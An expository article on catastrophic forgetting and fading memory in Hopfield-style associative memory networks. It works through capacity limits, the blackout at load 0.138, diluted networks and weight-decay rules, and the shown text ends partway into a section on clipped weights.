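# Catastrophic forgetting and fading memory in neural networks

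## What do "catastrophic forgetting" and "fading memory" mean?

Catastrophic forgetting and fading memory are two ways in which a neural network loses what it has stored. In catastrophic forgetting, the network suddenly loses most or all of its memories. Fading memory is gradual, with old memories weakening as new ones arrive while recent ones stay usable. A network with a finite number of connections cannot keep storing new memories forever without losing some. Physicists, neuroscientists, machine-learning researchers and control engineers do not all use these terms in the same sense, so a statement about catastrophic forgetting may be true in one sense and false in another.

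### How a network stores a pattern and completes it

A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons after brain cells, and the connections between them. In the simplest models, a neuron is either active or inactive. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one neuron pushes another towards activity (if positive) or away from it (if negative). In a recurrent network, the connections form loops, so the network's activity feeds back on itself. A feedforward network has no loops, so signals pass through it once, from input to output.

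A memory in such a network is a pattern of active and inactive neurons, stored in the weights. The usual way to store it is Hebbian learning, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that a connection grows stronger when one cell repeatedly helps to fire another. In the simplest version, an active neuron has the value +1 and an inactive one −1, and the weight between two neurons rises when their values agree and falls when they differ. Seung (2002) remarks in *The Hopfield model* that this is a slightly odd reading of Hebb, since two inactive neurons also strengthen their connection.

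A network of eight neurons is enough to show what the rule achieves. Suppose the pattern has neurons 1 to 4 active and 5 to 8 inactive:

+ + + + − − − −

The Hebbian rule gives a weight of +1/8 to any two neurons on the same side of the divide and −1/8 to any two on opposite sides. Now start the network from a damaged copy, with neurons 1 and 5 in the wrong state:

− + + + + − − −

Each neuron multiplies every neuron's value by the connecting weight, adds up the results and takes the sign of the total as its new state. For neuron 1, the six undamaged neurons contribute +6/8 between them and the two damaged ones −2/8. The total is +1/2, so neuron 1 switches on. Neuron 5 gets −1/2 and switches off. The other six also get totals that match their present states, and they stay as they are. The pattern is complete again, and further updates change nothing. (Each neuron counts its own value here,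 which keeps the arithmetic short. The original model leaves that term out, with the same result in this case.)

Seung gives the general form in terms of m, the overlap between the network's state and the stored pattern. This is the number of neurons in the right state minus the number in the wrong state, divided by the total number of neurons, N. With a single stored pattern, every neuron receives an input of size m toward that pattern. As long as m is above zero, each update can only raise it, until it reaches 1, so the stored pattern is an attractor, a state to which the network's activity returns from nearby states. If five of the eight neurons start out wrong, m is negative, and the network settles into the mirror image of the pattern, which the same weights also store as a by-product.

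The physicist John Hopfield made this kind of network famous. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) described it as a memory that finds an item from part of its content. For example, the fragment "& Wannier, (1941)" should be enough to retrieve a journal reference with both authors, the journal, the volume and the page. In simulations with 30 neurons and five stored patterns, the network reached the nearest pattern more than 90% of the time when the cue differed from it by up to five neurons. With twelve neurons altered, it did so about 20% of the time, twice the rate expected by chance.

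Patterns stored in the same weights can disturb each other's recall, which is called interference. Suppose the eight-neuron network is in its first pattern and also stores a second, which agrees with the first at six neurons and differs at two. The first pattern still gives each neuron an input of strength 1 in the right direction. The second adds an input of strength 1/2, which helps at the six neurons where the patterns agree and hinders at the other two. One such pattern is too weak to flip a neuron, but three that all differ from the first at the same neuron push it the wrong way with a combined strength of 1.5, and it flips. For random patterns, whether recall survives interference depends on the load α, the number of stored patterns divided by N. The storage capacity, the largest number of patterns a network can hold and still recall, was about 0.15N in Hopfield's simulations and about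 0.14N in later theory.

### Gros's contrast between erasure and fading

The physicist Claudius Gros's textbook *Complex Adaptive Dynamical Systems, a Primer* (Gros, 2008) describes two things that can happen to old memories when a network exceeds this capacity, and the following sections test that account. In a chapter on what a brain-like "cognitive system" would need, Gros observes that no system can acquire and store new information forever. In catastrophic forgetting, the system completely erases all its stored memories as soon as it exceeds its storage capacity. In fading memory, new impressions gradually overwrite old memories that the system has seldom reactivated. Fading depends on both age and disuse, so an old memory that the system often revisits could outlast a newer one.

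Gros distinguishes distributed coding, in which half of a network's neurons are active on average, from sparse coding, in which only a few are active at any time. The eight-neuron example uses distributed coding. Gros notes that sparse networks store substantially more, that the capacity of distributed ones grows only in proportion to N (typically 14% of N), and that only a few percent of the brain's neurons are active at once. Gros then claims that recurrent networks, meaning those whose layout is dominated by loops, forget catastrophically if they use distributed coding, and that cognitive systems can only work with a fading memory. Gros does not derive these claims in the passage.

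Many researchers use "distributed" more loosely than Gros does, for any scheme in which each memory involves many neurons and each neuron serves many memories. For example, *Stochastic consolidation of lifelong memory* (Shaham, Chandra and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit's memories as distributed even though only 1% of its neurons are active in each. By Gros's definition that circuit is sparse, so the claim does not apply to it.

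The claim is also not settled doctrine. The publisher's description of the 2015 edition of Gros's *Complex and Adaptive Dynamical Systems* still mentions the cognitive-system approach to the brain, but the fifth edition, Gros (2024), has no chapter on cognitive systems and a new one on machine learning. This doesn't show that Gros came to think the claim wrong, since authors drop chapters for many reasons. The claim is still a short statement of a common view, and it is precise enough to check.

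"Fading" is harder to define, because Gros gives it a much narrower meaning in a second footnote in the same passage. In the main text, he requires only gradual overwriting. In the footnote, he writes that, for a mathematically precise definition, a memory is fading when forgetting is scale-invariant, that is, when it follows a power law. Exponential decay is gradual but not scale-invariant. Suppose that a memory's trace, meaning what remains of it in the weights, decays exponentially, halving with every ten new memories. The trace falls to a half after ten memories, about a thousandth after 100, and a negligible amount after 1,000. If the trace instead falls in inverse proportion to the memory's age, starting from the same half at age ten, it is a twentieth after 100 memories and a two-hundredth after 1,000. Making the memory ten times older always divides this trace by ten, so the decay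 has no characteristic time, which is what "scale-invariant" means. Exponential decay does have one, here the ten memories it takes to halve the trace.

Both of these losses are gradual, but only the second is fading in the sense of the footnote. A network could therefore avoid catastrophic forgetting without having a fading memory in that strict sense. A network that loses its old memories and keeps its new ones is enough to refute the claim about collapse, even if it does not follow a power law.

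The footnote also leaves unclear whether the power law applies to the trace or to the network's ability to recall the memory, and these can behave differently. Shaham and colleagues describe a network whose traces shrink smoothly and exponentially with age. Recall is nearly perfect up to a critical age and fails almost completely beyond it, because it depends on whether the trace is strong enough to overcome the interference. The forgetting curve, which plots the chance of recall against a memory's age, therefore drops sharply even though nothing abrupt has happened in the weights. Shaham and colleagues call this "age-dependent" catastrophic forgetting, to distinguish it from the "global" kind, in which memories of every age become unrecallable together. Gros's definition covers only the global kind, called overload collapse here. A network that keeps storing new memories by letting the oldest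 ones go is called a palimpsest network, after the parchments that scribes scraped and reused, and the critical age is its memory horizon.

### Too much to store, or the wrong order of learning

Most recent papers use "catastrophic forgetting" to mean the rapid, drastic drop in a neural network's performance on one task when it is then trained on another. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) traces this use to experiments by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and by Ratcliff in 1990. A few years earlier, Hinton and colleagues had guessed that such forgetting would be mild, because the many small weight changes made for a new task might largely cancel out in their effect on the old one. The experiments found severe forgetting even after a little training on the new data. McCloskey and Cohen chose the word "catastrophic" because the loss was so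 much worse than anything seen in people.

In catastrophic forgetting, the network has enough capacity for both tasks. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that the same network learns both if training mixes examples of the two instead of presenting one task after the other. Shaham and colleagues distinguish the two senses by whether capacity is the problem. Deep-learning researchers assume that the network could learn all the data if all of it were always available, and that the difficulty comes from the data arriving piece by piece. Researchers who model long-term memory assume that there is too much to store, so having everything available at once would not help.

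This gives a practical test for telling overload collapse from the second phenomenon, sequential forgetting. If the network still fails when it learns everything together, that points to overload. The test works for the eight-neuron network because its Hebbian weights are a sum over patterns, which is the same in any order. If such a network holds too many patterns, reordering them won't help. Order does matter in a network that learns by repeatedly correcting its errors, because each correction starts from the weights that earlier training left behind, and the most recent data have the most influence. The two problems can occur together when a network learns piece by piece and also has too much to learn.

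Gros's claim is about overload collapse, since the definition refers to a system that exceeds its storage capacity. The extensive evidence that networks lose an old task while learning a new one therefore does not support the claim, and a training method that prevents this sequential forgetting does not refute it.

### Memory in the weights and memory in the activity

The memories discussed so far are stored in the weights, but a recurrent network also keeps information in its current activity. *Learning to Control Rapidly Changing Synaptic Connections* (Irie and Schmidhuber, 2022) describes the usual division in artificial networks. Long-term memory is in the weights, which training adjusts and which then normally stay fixed. Short-term memory is in the activations of the neurons. At each step the network combines the new input with its own previous output, so earlier inputs continue to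 affect later outputs. Gros describes a similar division in the brain, with long-term memory in the strengths of the synapses (the connections between nerve cells) and working memory in firing that persists for up to several minutes after a stimulus ends. The division isn't strict, because the networks Irie and Schmidhuber study have "fast weights", which change at every step as the input comes in and so hold short-term memory in the connections themselves.

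Engineers have long used "fading memory" for a property of the activity. Boyd and Chua (1985) brought the term into circuit theory in *Fading Memory and the Problem of Approximating Nonlinear Operators with Volterra Series*. Bainier, Chaillet and colleagues (2026) trace the idea further back in *State-space fading memory*, to Bernard Coleman's work on materials such as polymers. They explain it with two identical electronic devices whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them. The devices receive different currents up to a certain moment and the same current from then on. At first their voltages still differ because of the earlier currents, but if the devices have fading memory, the difference dies away.

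To make this exact, Bainier and colleagues weight each past difference between the inputs by a function of how long ago it occurred, the memory kernel. The kernel must be continuous, must never increase as the delay grows, and must approach zero. The output difference then has to stay within a bound set by the largest of these weighted differences, plus a term for unequal starting states that vanishes with time. No power law comes into it. An exponential kernel is in fact the common choice, and a simple low-pass filter satisfies the definition with one, so the standard example of fading memory in engineering is a case that Gros's footnote would exclude. (Even for activity there are several related notions, such as echo states and input forgetting, which researchers often treat as interchangeable and which, as Ortega and Rossmannek (2025), in *Echoes of the Past*, show, are not always equivalent.)

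Fading in this sense is unrelated to whether the weights can hold one more pattern. It also conflicts with how an attractor network recalls. Such a network can settle into two different stored patterns when started from two different cues, and it stays in whichever pattern it reaches, so the difference between the cues never dies away. This persistence makes the network useful as a memory. The "memory" in Gros's claim about "fading memory" must therefore mean the memories in the weights.

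### The claim in testable form

Under these definitions, the claim is that a recurrent network in which about half of the neurons are active in each memory can't recall any of its stored patterns once it has stored more than its capacity.

Recurrence and distributed coding may not be enough to cause collapse, which may also require a particular rule for changing the weights. In the paper that made these networks famous, Hopfield reported that adding memories beyond capacity makes every stored state irretrievable unless the network has some way to forget old memories. He described one: if the weights cannot grow past a fixed limit, the network keeps its recent memories and loses those from the distant past. The loops and the proportion of active neurons are the same in both cases, and only the treatment of the weights differs.

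## Why can a recurrent network lose every memory at once?

A short calculation shows why recall in a Hopfield network with unlimited weights gets worse as patterns accumulate. But the calculation gives tiny error rates near the storage limit, so it doesn't explain why recall fails all at once. The sudden failure comes from the network's recurrent connections, which turn a few errors into many.

### Signal and interference

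Take a network of N neurons that stores P random patterns. In each pattern, every neuron has an equal chance of being active (+1) or inactive (−1), so this is distributed coding in Gros's strict sense. Write ξᵢ¹ for the state of neuron i in pattern 1, ξᵢ² for its state in pattern 2, and so on. The Hebbian weight between neurons i and j is

wᵢⱼ = (1/N) (ξᵢ¹ξⱼ¹ + ξᵢ²ξⱼ² + … + ξᵢᴾξⱼᴾ),

and no neuron connects to itself. Every pattern adds either +1/N or −1/N to each weight, so no pattern counts for more than another.

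To check whether the network stays in pattern 1, we set it to exactly that pattern. Neuron i then receives the sum of wᵢⱼξⱼ¹ over all the other neurons j. Pattern 1's part of each weight contributes ξᵢ¹ξⱼ¹ξⱼ¹/N, which equals ξᵢ¹/N because ξⱼ¹ξⱼ¹ is always 1. These contributions add up to ξᵢ¹, apart from a correction of size 1/N. This sum is the signal, and it pushes neuron i toward the right state with strength 1.

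The rest of the input is interference from the other patterns. Each pattern contributes about N terms, and each term is +1/N or −1/N with equal probability. The interference is therefore a sum of about PN random terms, each with a variance of 1/N². The variances of independent terms add, so the total variance is PN/N² = P/N, which is the load α, and the typical size of the interference is √α. With 1,000 neurons and 100 patterns, about 100,000 terms of size 1/1,000 mostly cancel and typically leave about 0.32, compared with a signal of 1.

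A neuron goes wrong only if the interference opposes the signal and is larger than 1. A sum of so many terms follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, so the chance of an error is the area of the bell curve's tail beyond 1/√α standard deviations. In a network of 1,000 neurons, the first update has these effects:

- With 100 patterns (α = 0.10), the tail begins at 3.16 standard deviations. The error rate is 0.08%, or less than one wrong neuron on average.
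- With 138 patterns (α = 0.138), it begins at 2.69 standard deviations. The error rate is 0.36%, or between three and four wrong neurons.
- With 200 patterns (α = 0.20), it begins at 2.24 standard deviations. The error rate is 1.3%, or about 13 wrong neurons.

The calculation relies on the patterns being unrelated. Fee, in the MIT lecture *Hopfield Networks*, calls the interference "crosstalk" and points out that it vanishes if the patterns are orthogonal, meaning that any two agree at exactly half of the neurons. Random patterns are only nearly orthogonal, and their small overlaps add up. Similar patterns interfere much more.

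### How a few errors become many

At α = 0.20, almost 99% of the neurons are still correct after one update. But a recurrent network keeps updating, and the second update starts from a state that contains the errors of the first.

The errors weaken the signal, whose strength equals the overlap m between the network's state and the pattern. With 1.3% of the neurons wrong, m is about 0.975. If the errors had no other effect, the error rate would rise only from 1.3% to 1.5% over the next few updates and stay there.

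Errors also strengthen the interference that causes them, and this feedback is why the network can lose every memory at once. A neuron flips because the other patterns together pushed it that way, so the flip moves the network's state slightly toward those patterns. They then push harder on all the other neurons, and some of those flip too. Since every pair of neurons is connected in both directions, a disturbance can return to the neuron where it began after two updates.

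Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, calculated where this process ends. They borrowed their method from the physics of spin glasses, magnetic materials whose atoms push one another in conflicting directions. Their calculation treats a very large network. At zero temperature, which means that the neurons follow their inputs without random noise, the settled state near a pattern satisfies

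m = erf( m / √(2αr) ),

r = 1 / (1 − C)²,

C = √( 2/(παr) ) · exp( −m²/(2αr) ).

Here erf is the error function, which gives areas under the bell curve. The first equation repeats the previous section's calculation with two changes: the signal is m instead of 1, and the variance of the interference is αr instead of α. Feedback causes the factor r. C measures how many neurons a small extra push would flip. If the state leans slightly toward another pattern, the neurons' response adds a second lean C times the size of the first, then a third C² times the size of the first, and so on. The sum 1 + C + C² + … is 1/(1 − C), so feedback multiplies the variance by 1/(1 − C)².

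The three equations reduce to one. Let y stand for m/√(2αr), which compares the signal with the interference. Then

erf(y)/y − (2/√π) exp(−y²) = √(2α).

The left side is zero at y = 0, rises to a maximum of about 0.525 near y = 1.51, and falls back toward zero as y grows. At low loads, the equation therefore has two solutions with nonzero overlap, and the one with the larger overlap is stable. As the load rises, the two solutions approach each other and meet at the top of the curve, where α = 0.525²/2, or about 0.138. Above that load, the only solution is m = 0.

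At the meeting point, the overlap is still 0.967, so the collapse gives little warning. Just below the critical load, a settled network has about 1.6% of its neurons wrong (Amit and colleagues round this to 1.5%), which is good recall by ordinary standards. One update from a perfect copy produces only 0.36% errors, but feedback then increases them and raises the variance of the interference by about half (r = 1.49). With a few more patterns, the errors no longer level off. Each rise in interference brings more neurons close to switching, which raises the interference again, until the state matches the pattern no better than chance.

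A network that has lost its memories still settles into a stable state. Physicists assign each state of the network an energy, which never rises as the neurons update one by one, so the network settles at the bottom of an energy valley. Below the critical load, each stored pattern has a valley close to it. Amit and colleagues found that the network also has valleys unrelated to any single pattern, called spin-glass states, at every load. Above a load of about 0.051, these are deeper than the recall valleys, but the recall valleys remain usable because the energy barriers around them grow in proportion to N. At 0.138, the recall valleys disappear and only the spin-glass states are left. Physicists often call this transition the "blackout catastrophe", as *Inertial Asynchronous Computation* (2026) does.

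The blackout is not quite complete in a network without noise. Amit and colleagues note that some states that partly overlap with a stored memory may survive above the limit, meaning that flipping any single neuron does not lower the energy. But no high energy barriers surround these states, so with a little random noise the network soon leaves them.

Blended memories are a different kind of failure. In a demonstration Fee showed, a network that stored pictures of a face, a globe and a penguin settled into the face with part of the penguin's head on top. Fee blames such states on storing too many memories, but similarity between the pictures is a likelier cause, because three pictures are a tiny load for a network with that many pixels. In Amit and colleagues' theory, which assumes random patterns, even blends of three memories are stable only when the load is below about 0.03, far below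 the network's limit.

The derivation of the 0.138 figure uses mathematical copies of the network and assumes that they all behave alike, which is known as replica symmetry. Amit and colleagues knew that this assumption fails at zero temperature, where it leads to an impossible negative entropy. For the recall states the discrepancy is very small, and they expected the true limit to be at most slightly higher. In a longer paper, Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1987) argued that the failure has a very weak effect on recall, and their simulations supported this. The figure also agrees with Hopfield's simulations.

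### Recall with and without errors

Amit and colleagues showed that two limits on capacity that seemed to conflict in 1985 were both right, because they concerned different questions. Hopfield's simulations gave a limit proportional to N. Gérard Weisbuch and Edward Posner had proved that the exact patterns are stable only if their number is below N/(2 ln N), which is a much smaller share of N in a large network.

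At low loads, the expected number of wrong neurons in a settled state is about

N √(α/2π) · exp( −1/(2α) ).

The fraction of wrong neurons shrinks quickly as the load falls. At a given load, this fraction is the same for any N, so a larger network has more wrong neurons and needs a lower load to bring their number down to zero. A network of 1,000 neurons can recall up to about 72 patterns without errors, compared with 138 if a few errors are allowed. With a million neurons, the limits are about 36,000 and 138,000.

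The network loses all its memories only when it passes the looser limit. Passing the stricter limit alone just makes a few neurons settle in the wrong state. Gros's figure of 14% of N is the looser limit, so it is the right one for a claim about catastrophic forgetting.

### The same weights without the feedback

If feedback causes the sudden failure, removing it should make the failure gradual. The simplest way to remove it is to stop after one update. The network then behaves like a feedforward one, and its error rate is the area under the tail of the bell curve, which grows smoothly with the load. Even with as many patterns as neurons (α = 1), one update from a perfect copy of a stored pattern leaves 84% of the neurons in the correct state.

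One update can also repair a damaged copy at loads where settled recall is impossible. Suppose 10% of a cue's neurons, chosen at random, are wrong, so that m = 0.8. At a load of α = 0.20, the first update reduces the share of wrong neurons to 3.7%, but later updates undo the repair.

A network can also keep updating without much feedback if its loops are long enough. In *An Exactly Solvable Asymmetric Neural Network Model*, Derrida, Gardner and Zippelius (1987) randomly removed almost all the connections from a Hopfield network. They removed each direction separately, so a neuron almost never receives a direct connection back from one it influences. The remaining weights still follow the Hebbian rule, and half the neurons are still active in each pattern.

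To see what this does, trace a neuron's state backward in time. It depends on the neurons that send it connections, which depend on the neurons that send connections to them, and so on. In the full network, this family tree contains the same neurons over and over after only two steps. In the diluted network, for any fixed number of updates, the tree almost never contains the same neuron twice. The loops exist, but they are so long that a neuron's error does not come back to it. The neuron's inputs remain independent of one another, and the interference does not grow as errors accumulate. For a large number of connections per neuron and no noise, the overlap after each update is simply

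new m = erf( m / √(2α) ).

This is the first of the three equations above with r = 1. Here the load α must be defined per connection, as the number of patterns divided by the number of connections each neuron receives. Derrida explains in *Introduction to neural network models* that this definition covers both networks, since a neuron in the full network has N − 1 connections and the load per connection is practically the same as the load per neuron.

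Recall is possible in the diluted network as long as a small overlap grows from one update to the next, which requires α to be below 2/π, or about 0.637. Near that limit, the overlap is proportional to the square root of the distance between α and the limit, so it reaches zero without a jump. Derrida and colleagues contrast this with the jump in the full network. In the combined equation, the difference comes from the feedback term, (2/√π) exp(−y²). Without it, the left side is highest at y = 0, where the overlap is zero, so recall quality declines to zero before the last solution disappears.

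The table gives the percentage of neurons in the wrong state, calculated from these equations. A value of 50% would mean that the network's state is unrelated to the pattern.

| Load per connection | One update from a perfect copy | Full network, settled | Diluted network, settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.08% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| 0.138 (just below the limit) | 0.36% | 1.6% | 0.38% |
| 0.20 | 1.3% | no recall | 1.5% |
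| 0.40 | 5.7% | no recall | 11% |
| 0.60 | 9.8% | no recall | 34% |
| 0.65 | 11% | no recall | no recall |

The diluted network matters for Gros's claim because it has loops and uses distributed coding, yet does not fail suddenly. Its recall gets worse gradually as the load increases, and above a load of 0.637 it recalls none of its patterns, old or new. Recurrence and distributed coding are therefore not enough to cause an abrupt collapse. The loops must also be short enough to return errors to the neurons that caused them.

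The comparison is limited because the exact solution requires the number of connections per neuron to be much smaller than the logarithm of N, which is only about 14 for a million neurons. The diluted network also differs in two ways, having fewer connections and making the remaining ones one-way, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributes. The higher limit doesn't mean that the diluted network holds more patterns in total, because each of its neurons has so few connections. Its capacity per connection is higher, and Derrida and colleagues note that this remains true after accounting for storage, since a symmetric network needs only one number for each pair of neurons while an asymmetric one needs two.

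Networks with a higher capacity can also fail abruptly. Some newer versions of the Hopfield network replace connections between pairs of neurons with interactions among larger groups. *Transient dynamics of associative memory models* (Clark, 2025) describes a family of these networks in which the number of patterns can grow as N², N³ or a higher power of N, depending on the size of the groups. Their stable recall states still disappear abruptly at this higher limit.

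### Why all the patterns fail together

This argument for one pattern extends to all of them because the Hebbian weights are a sum in which each pattern appears once, with the same factor 1/N. When the network is in any stored pattern, that pattern gives a signal of strength 1 and the others add interference of variance α. If the patterns are random and the network is large, a load that makes one pattern unrecallable therefore makes them all unrecallable.

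Amit and colleagues count 2αN equivalent recall states, one for each of the αN patterns and one for each mirror image. These states all have the same energy and the same overlap with their own pattern, and they vanish at the same load.

The order in which patterns arrive makes no difference to the weights, so when a new pattern pushes the network over its limit, the network can't recall any of its patterns, including the new one. Order does matter under rules that let weights decay or stop growing, because these rules give recent patterns a stronger trace.

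The network also doesn't lose every memory at once when some of the stored patterns resemble each other. Derrida and colleagues worked out what happens in the diluted network when two patterns are similar and the rest are unrelated. If the two have an overlap of 0.2, so that they agree at 60% of the neurons, the network can recall them separately up to a load of 0.41. Between 0.41 and 0.92, it settles into the same mixture of the two for either pattern. Unrelated patterns are lost at 0.64, so the blurred memory of the pair outlasts them.

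In a network of realistic size, chance has a similar though smaller effect. Some random patterns happen to overlap more with the others, or to receive stronger interference at a few neurons, and these fail at a slightly lower load. All the patterns fail at exactly the same load only in the limit of infinite N. A small network has a range of loads at which only some patterns can be recalled.

### Unrecallable, but not erased

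A Hopfield network keeps every pattern's contribution in its weights, so its forgetting does not fit Gros's definition of catastrophic forgetting as erasure. When the 201st pattern is stored, the first still contributes exactly +1/N or −1/N to every weight, and its signal is still 1. Only the interference has grown, from a typical size of 0.32 at α = 0.10 to 0.45 at α = 0.20.

The loss is therefore reversible. The network with 1,000 neurons and 200 patterns recalls nothing, but subtracting the contributions of any 100 patterns from its weights makes the other 100 recallable again. The resulting weights are identical to those of a network that stored only those 100. This proves that the original weights still held the memories, but the method is of limited practical use because it requires knowing the 100 patterns to subtract.

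Clark also found surviving traces in how an overloaded network behaves before it settles, using a version in which the neurons' activity varies continuously. When it starts near a stored pattern, the network can move closer to it, often reaching a high overlap, before it drifts away. The valley beside the pattern has gone, but the landscape there is still nearly flat, so the network lingers. The one-update repair at α = 0.20 is a simple case of the same effect. When recall is measured by the highest overlap reached along the way instead of the final one, it declines gradually as the load passes the limit. Clark concludes that the blackout appears largely because recall is judged only by the network's final state, and suggests that the brain may use this temporary recall.

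That suggestion is hard to put into practice, because something would have to read out the memory at the right moment. In *Short-term plasticity recalls forgotten memories through a trampoline mechanism*, Del Gaudio, Ghimenti and Ganguli (2025) tested a way for the network to hold on to the memory. They gave every connection two parts. The long-term part is the usual Hebbian sum and never changes. The short-term part strengthens connections between neurons that are currently active together, and fades when the activity changes. It lowers the energy around any state the network has just visited, as a heavy ball presses down a trampoline.

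Simulations with 20,000 neurons and a load above 0.138 started the network at an overlap of about 0.46 with a stored pattern. Without short-term plasticity, the overlap rose to 0.82 and then slowly decayed to zero. Weak short-term plasticity delayed the decay. When its strength passed about 0.8 in the model's units, the overlap stopped decaying and stayed well above zero. Short-term plasticity worked best when it acted over about two time units, roughly the time the network takes to make its closest approach to the pattern. If it acts faster, it only follows the network's activity, and if it acts more slowly, it responds after the network has moved away from the pattern.

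The rise in overlap from 0.46 to 0.82 is good evidence that the traces survive, because it took place with the short-term part switched off. The additional information about the pattern can only have come from the long-term weights, which were supposedly past the point of forgetting. Short-term plasticity only kept the network from moving away from the pattern.

It also did not raise the capacity in the usual sense. Del Gaudio and colleagues found that the highest load at which stable recall states exist is still 0.138, with small gains only for neurons that respond less sharply to their input. The recovery depends on a cue that is already fairly close to the pattern. The short-term rule also strengthens whatever state the network is in, so it can hold the network in a state that is not a real memory.

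### How a single memory disappears

The theory of collapse describes very large networks with a fixed set of patterns, and it tracks only the overlap. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (Essex, Janson and colleagues, 2025) examines individual attractors in a small network as it learns. The network had 3,240 different weights and 81 neurons whose activity varied continuously. It received six random patterns in turn, for 12 time units each, and the cycle repeated for 6,000 time units while a Hebbian rule adjusted the weights.

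Researchers froze the weights at many moments during learning, removed the input and located the resting states of the frozen network. Some were attractors, and others were saddles, which draw the network in from some directions and let it escape in others. They compared each moment with the next to follow each attractor from its appearance to its disappearance.

At first the network had a single attractor, with all activity at zero. After 6.5 time units this became unstable and two new attractors formed beside it. Later, more attractors appeared, each together with a saddle, where neither had existed before. Memories disappeared through the reverse process, a saddle-node bifurcation in which an attractor and a saddle moved toward each other, merged and vanished. Although the weights changed smoothly throughout, each memory was lost suddenly.

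Some of these losses occurred while the network was still training on the same six patterns. The fifth pattern had its own attractor after 500 time units but had lost it by 2,000. At the end of training, four patterns had their own attractors, the first and fifth shared one, and three other attractors matched no pattern. In a second set of six random patterns with the same statistics, every pattern got its own attractor, so the outcome depended heavily on the particular patterns. Essex and colleagues then switched the network from the first set to a new one. About 65 time units later, before the network had been through the new set once, an attractor for one of the old patterns merged with a saddle and vanished.

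The collapse at a load of 0.138 has the same mathematical form. A stable solution and an unstable one approach each other and disappear together, so the overlap falls abruptly from 0.967 to zero. In a very large network with equal weights, this happens for every pattern at the same load, whereas in the 81-neuron network it happened to individual attractors (in mirror-image pairs) at different times.

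The experiment explains how smooth changes in the weights can cause a sudden loss, but Essex and colleagues did not observe a collapse from overload. Six patterns in 81 neurons is a load of only 0.074 patterns per neuron, and they did not estimate their network's capacity, which they describe as an unsolved problem for networks of this type. The loss after the switch to new patterns is sequential forgetting. They propose that all such losses happen when the changing weights cross a boundary between regions with different sets of attractors. They mapped the boundary completely only for a network of three neurons, which temporarily lost both of its attractors during training. For 81 neurons, they computed only one slice of one boundary, at a point where memories formed.

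This network's learning rule also differs from the plain Hebbian sum because each weight decays toward zero unless current activity renews it. Old traces therefore weaken, whereas in an overloaded Hopfield network they keep their full strength.

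## How can the same network lose its oldest memories first?

A Hopfield network with unlimited weights loses all its patterns together because their traces are equally strong. If traces weaken with age, the network loses its oldest memories first. Either of two small changes to the Hebbian rule is enough to weaken traces this way. The network can shrink all its weights slightly whenever it stores a new pattern, or it can stop each weight from growing past a fixed limit. Neither change alters the loops or the proportion of active neurons. A recurrent network with distributed coding can therefore keep storing patterns far beyond its capacity and still recall the recent ones, so Gros's claim does not hold in general.

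Hopfield suggested limiting the weights in one paragraph of his 1982 paper, and two groups developed rules of this kind in 1986. Parisi (1986), in *A memory which forgets*, capped the strength of the connections and reported that, with well-chosen parameters, the network never reaches the "total confusion" of the original model. Jean-Pierre Nadal, Gérard Toulouse, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Stanislas Dehaene proposed storing each new pattern more strongly than the one before. Mézard, Nadal and Toulouse (1986), in *Solvable models of working memories*, calculated the capacity of this second scheme. They credited Hopfield with the original suggestion, which they said Nadal's group should have pointed out in its first paper.

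### Weights that decay

If every pattern is stored more strongly than the last, the weights grow exponentially. Mézard and colleagues avoided this by keeping the strength of new patterns constant and shrinking the old weights. The two versions are equivalent without random noise, because each neuron responds only to the sign of its total input, so only the relative strengths of the patterns matter.

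Suppose that a new pattern starts with a trace of 1, which falls to 1/e (about 37%) by the time τ more patterns have arrived. A pattern that is t patterns old then has a trace of e^(−t/τ). The variance of the interference is proportional to the sum of the squared traces of all the stored patterns. With unlimited weights, every trace stays at 1, so this sum equals the number of patterns and keeps growing. With decay it is

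1 + e^(−2/τ) + e^(−4/τ) + … ≈ τ/2.

However many patterns the network has stored, the interference is therefore the same as if it held τ/2 patterns at full strength.

Shaham and colleagues use this result to calculate the memory horizon of a network that never rehearses its memories. Their patterns are sparse, with only a fraction f of the neurons active, but the same argument works for half-active patterns. In the sparse network, the variance of the interference is fτ/(2N). A memory stays recallable as long as its trace is at least a times the typical size of the interference, where a depends only on f. The oldest recallable memory, of age t₀, just meets this condition:

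e^(−t₀/τ) = a √(fτ/2N).

Taking logarithms and solving for t₀ gives

t₀ = (τ/2) ln(τ₀/τ), where τ₀ = 2N/(f a²).

In the example from Shaham and colleagues, N is 8,000, f is 0.01 and τ is 2,240. For this f, a is about 4.7, so τ₀ is about 72,400. The typical interference is 0.037, and a memory needs a trace of at least 4.7 times that, or about 0.18. The trace falls to that level after about 3,900 new patterns, close to half the number of neurons. Shaham and colleagues give this horizon as about 1.73τ.

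Slower decay lengthens the horizon only up to a point. The formula gives the longest horizon when τ equals τ₀/e, which in this example means a decay time of about 26,600 patterns and a horizon of 13,300. If τ rises to 60,000, the horizon shrinks to about 5,600. Once τ passes 72,400, interference is so strong that even the newest pattern, with its full trace of 1, cannot be recalled, and the network collapses as completely as one without decay.

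For half-active patterns, with neuron values of +1 and −1, the formula holds without the factor f. A reasonable value for a is 2.7, the ratio of signal to interference at which the unlimited network fails (1/√0.138). The longest possible horizon is then about 0.05N. Mézard and colleagues' calculation also includes the feedback by which errors increase the interference. In terms of τ, they found that the horizon is longest when τ is about 0.12N and that the network recalls nothing when τ is above about 0.33N.

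*Multifractality in forgetful memories* (Behn, van Hemmen and colleagues, 1993) gives the capacity of this scheme as up to 0.05N in a large network. Mézard and colleagues simulated networks of up to 320 neurons and found a slightly higher capacity, 0.059N ± 0.005N. They attributed most of the difference to the small size of the networks.

Such a network can recall the most patterns soon after it starts from blank weights. Mézard and colleagues calculated that, with a decay rate close to the best one, it can recall every pattern until it has stored about 0.067N. It then starts to lose the oldest ones, and the number it can recall falls to about 0.05N and stays there. Recall accuracy falls only slightly, from just over 98% to about 97%.

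### Weights with a limit

In Parisi's rule, every new pattern moves each weight up or down by 1/√N, depending on whether the two neurons it connects agree. The rule also clips the weights, which means that a weight stops at a bound, A or −A, if a step would take it past that bound. For random patterns, each weight therefore follows a random walk between these bounds. With 10,000 neurons and A = 0.35, each step is 0.01 and a weight has 71 possible values.

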